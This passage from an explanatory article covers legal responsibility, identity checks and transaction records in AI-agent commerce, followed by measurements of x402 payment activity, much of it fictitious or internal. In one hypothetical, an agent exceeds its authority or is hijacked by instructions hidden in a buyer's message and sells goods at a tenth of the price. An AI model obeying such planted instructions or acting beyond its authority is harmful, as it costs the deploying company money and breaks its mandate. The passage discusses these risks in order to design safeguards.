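A buyer whose loss is larger than the deposit, or whose dispute is about what the two sides meant, needs somebody to hold responsible. Chan and colleagues point out that AI agents are not legal entities, so the buyer has to find a person or company behind the agent. That could be the company that built it, the company that deployed it or the user who instructed it.

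In April 2026 the heads of the American Arbitration Association, which settles commercial disputes outside the courts, and Integra Ledger, a blockchain company, published a proposal. Fisher and McCormack (2026), in *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce*, argue that the useful question is whose authority an agent carries and where that authority ends. They want four things on record for every transaction, in as much detail as the stakes justify. In the American Arbitration Association's *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce*, the association puts them as questions:

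- Who is ultimately behind the action?
- On whose behalf is that person acting?
- What did the parties agree, and on what terms?
- What authority did the agent have, and what were its limits?

The payment method partly determines whether a seller can identify who is behind an agent. An agent that pays through a processor such as Stripe relies on a chain of identity checks that leads to a real customer. If it pays from an anonymous cryptocurrency wallet, those checks are missing and the seller may have nobody to pursue. In October 2025, Visa and Mastercard both launched systems that extend their existing checks to purchases by agents.

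Fisher and McCormack see three further gaps. A completed payment doesn't record duties that continue after it, such as a warranty or a promise to keep data secret. If the two agents' records of their negotiation differ, nobody knows which is correct. And contract law assumes that a person considered the terms and decided to accept them, which is hard to show when an agent made the deal in seconds. They suggest recording the terms, the parties and the governing law on a blockchain that neither side controls.

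It can also be hard to establish which agent acted. A digital signature proves that someone used a particular key, but not who. Suppose a company runs a thousand instances that all sign with its key, and one of them sells goods at a tenth of the normal price. If the company accepts responsibility, the buyer may not care which instance it was. But the company may say that the agent exceeded its authority, or that the buyer hijacked it with instructions hidden in a message. Then both sides need to know which instance signed, what instructions it had, and whether a person approved the sale.

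Separate identifiers and records of human approval would help answer those questions. Chan and colleagues also suggest that parties could agree in advance to reverse a deal if an independent third party finds that one agent hijacked the other. They acknowledge that none of this settles how to divide liability between an employee, a manager and their company.

Fisher and McCormack claim that a cheat would have to defeat all four layers at once. This could only be true of an impostor. A properly identified company can still break its word, and the buyer would then have to bring a claim, which isn't worthwhile for a two-dollar purchase. Fisher and McCormack both run organisations that could sell parts of the system they propose. The need they describe is real, but their paper is an outline, with no draft rules on who pays when an agent defaults.

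### How much trade uses these systems

By 13 May 2026, the three networks that Xiong and colleagues studied had 173,473 registered agents. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description that listed a service, or roughly 12,000 agents in total. Among agents on Base whose payments they could trace, the median agent had received 70 cents and the average was $16.74.

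Ling and colleagues measured payments made through x402, the most widely used system for agent purchases. An agent requests a paid service, receives a price and signs a payment authorisation. An intermediary called a facilitator then submits the payment to a blockchain and covers the network fee. Facilitators don't return money, so x402 by itself offers no refund for a service that is never delivered.

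Between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026, Base recorded 136.7 million x402 payments worth $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each. Solana, another blockchain, recorded up to 49.5 million more, worth $9 million. Ling and colleagues traced the money before and after each payment on Base to see how much of the activity was real trade.

| Type of payment on Base | Share of payments |
|---|---|
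| Fictitious: the money went back to the same wallet or stayed in a closed loop | 21.2% |
| Internal: payer and recipient belonged to the same linked group of accounts | 63.8% |
| Neither: the money left any group that Ling and colleagues could identify | 15.0% |

The fictitious payments made up 54% of the value. That leaves at most $20.3 million of possibly genuine trade over nine months, less than the ransom that Change Healthcare's owner paid to BlackCat. Ling and colleagues could trace only $187,861 to a service they could name. That figure excludes any real service not listed in the main catalogue, so the true amount could be much higher. Because facilitators pay the fees, anyone can make millions of payments for almost nothing to appear busy.

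The catalogue listed 25,163 services on Base, but they led to only 811 recipients. Of these recipients, 249 had earned at least $10. When Ling and colleagues contacted the 910 websites behind the listings, 474 still responded with a request for payment.
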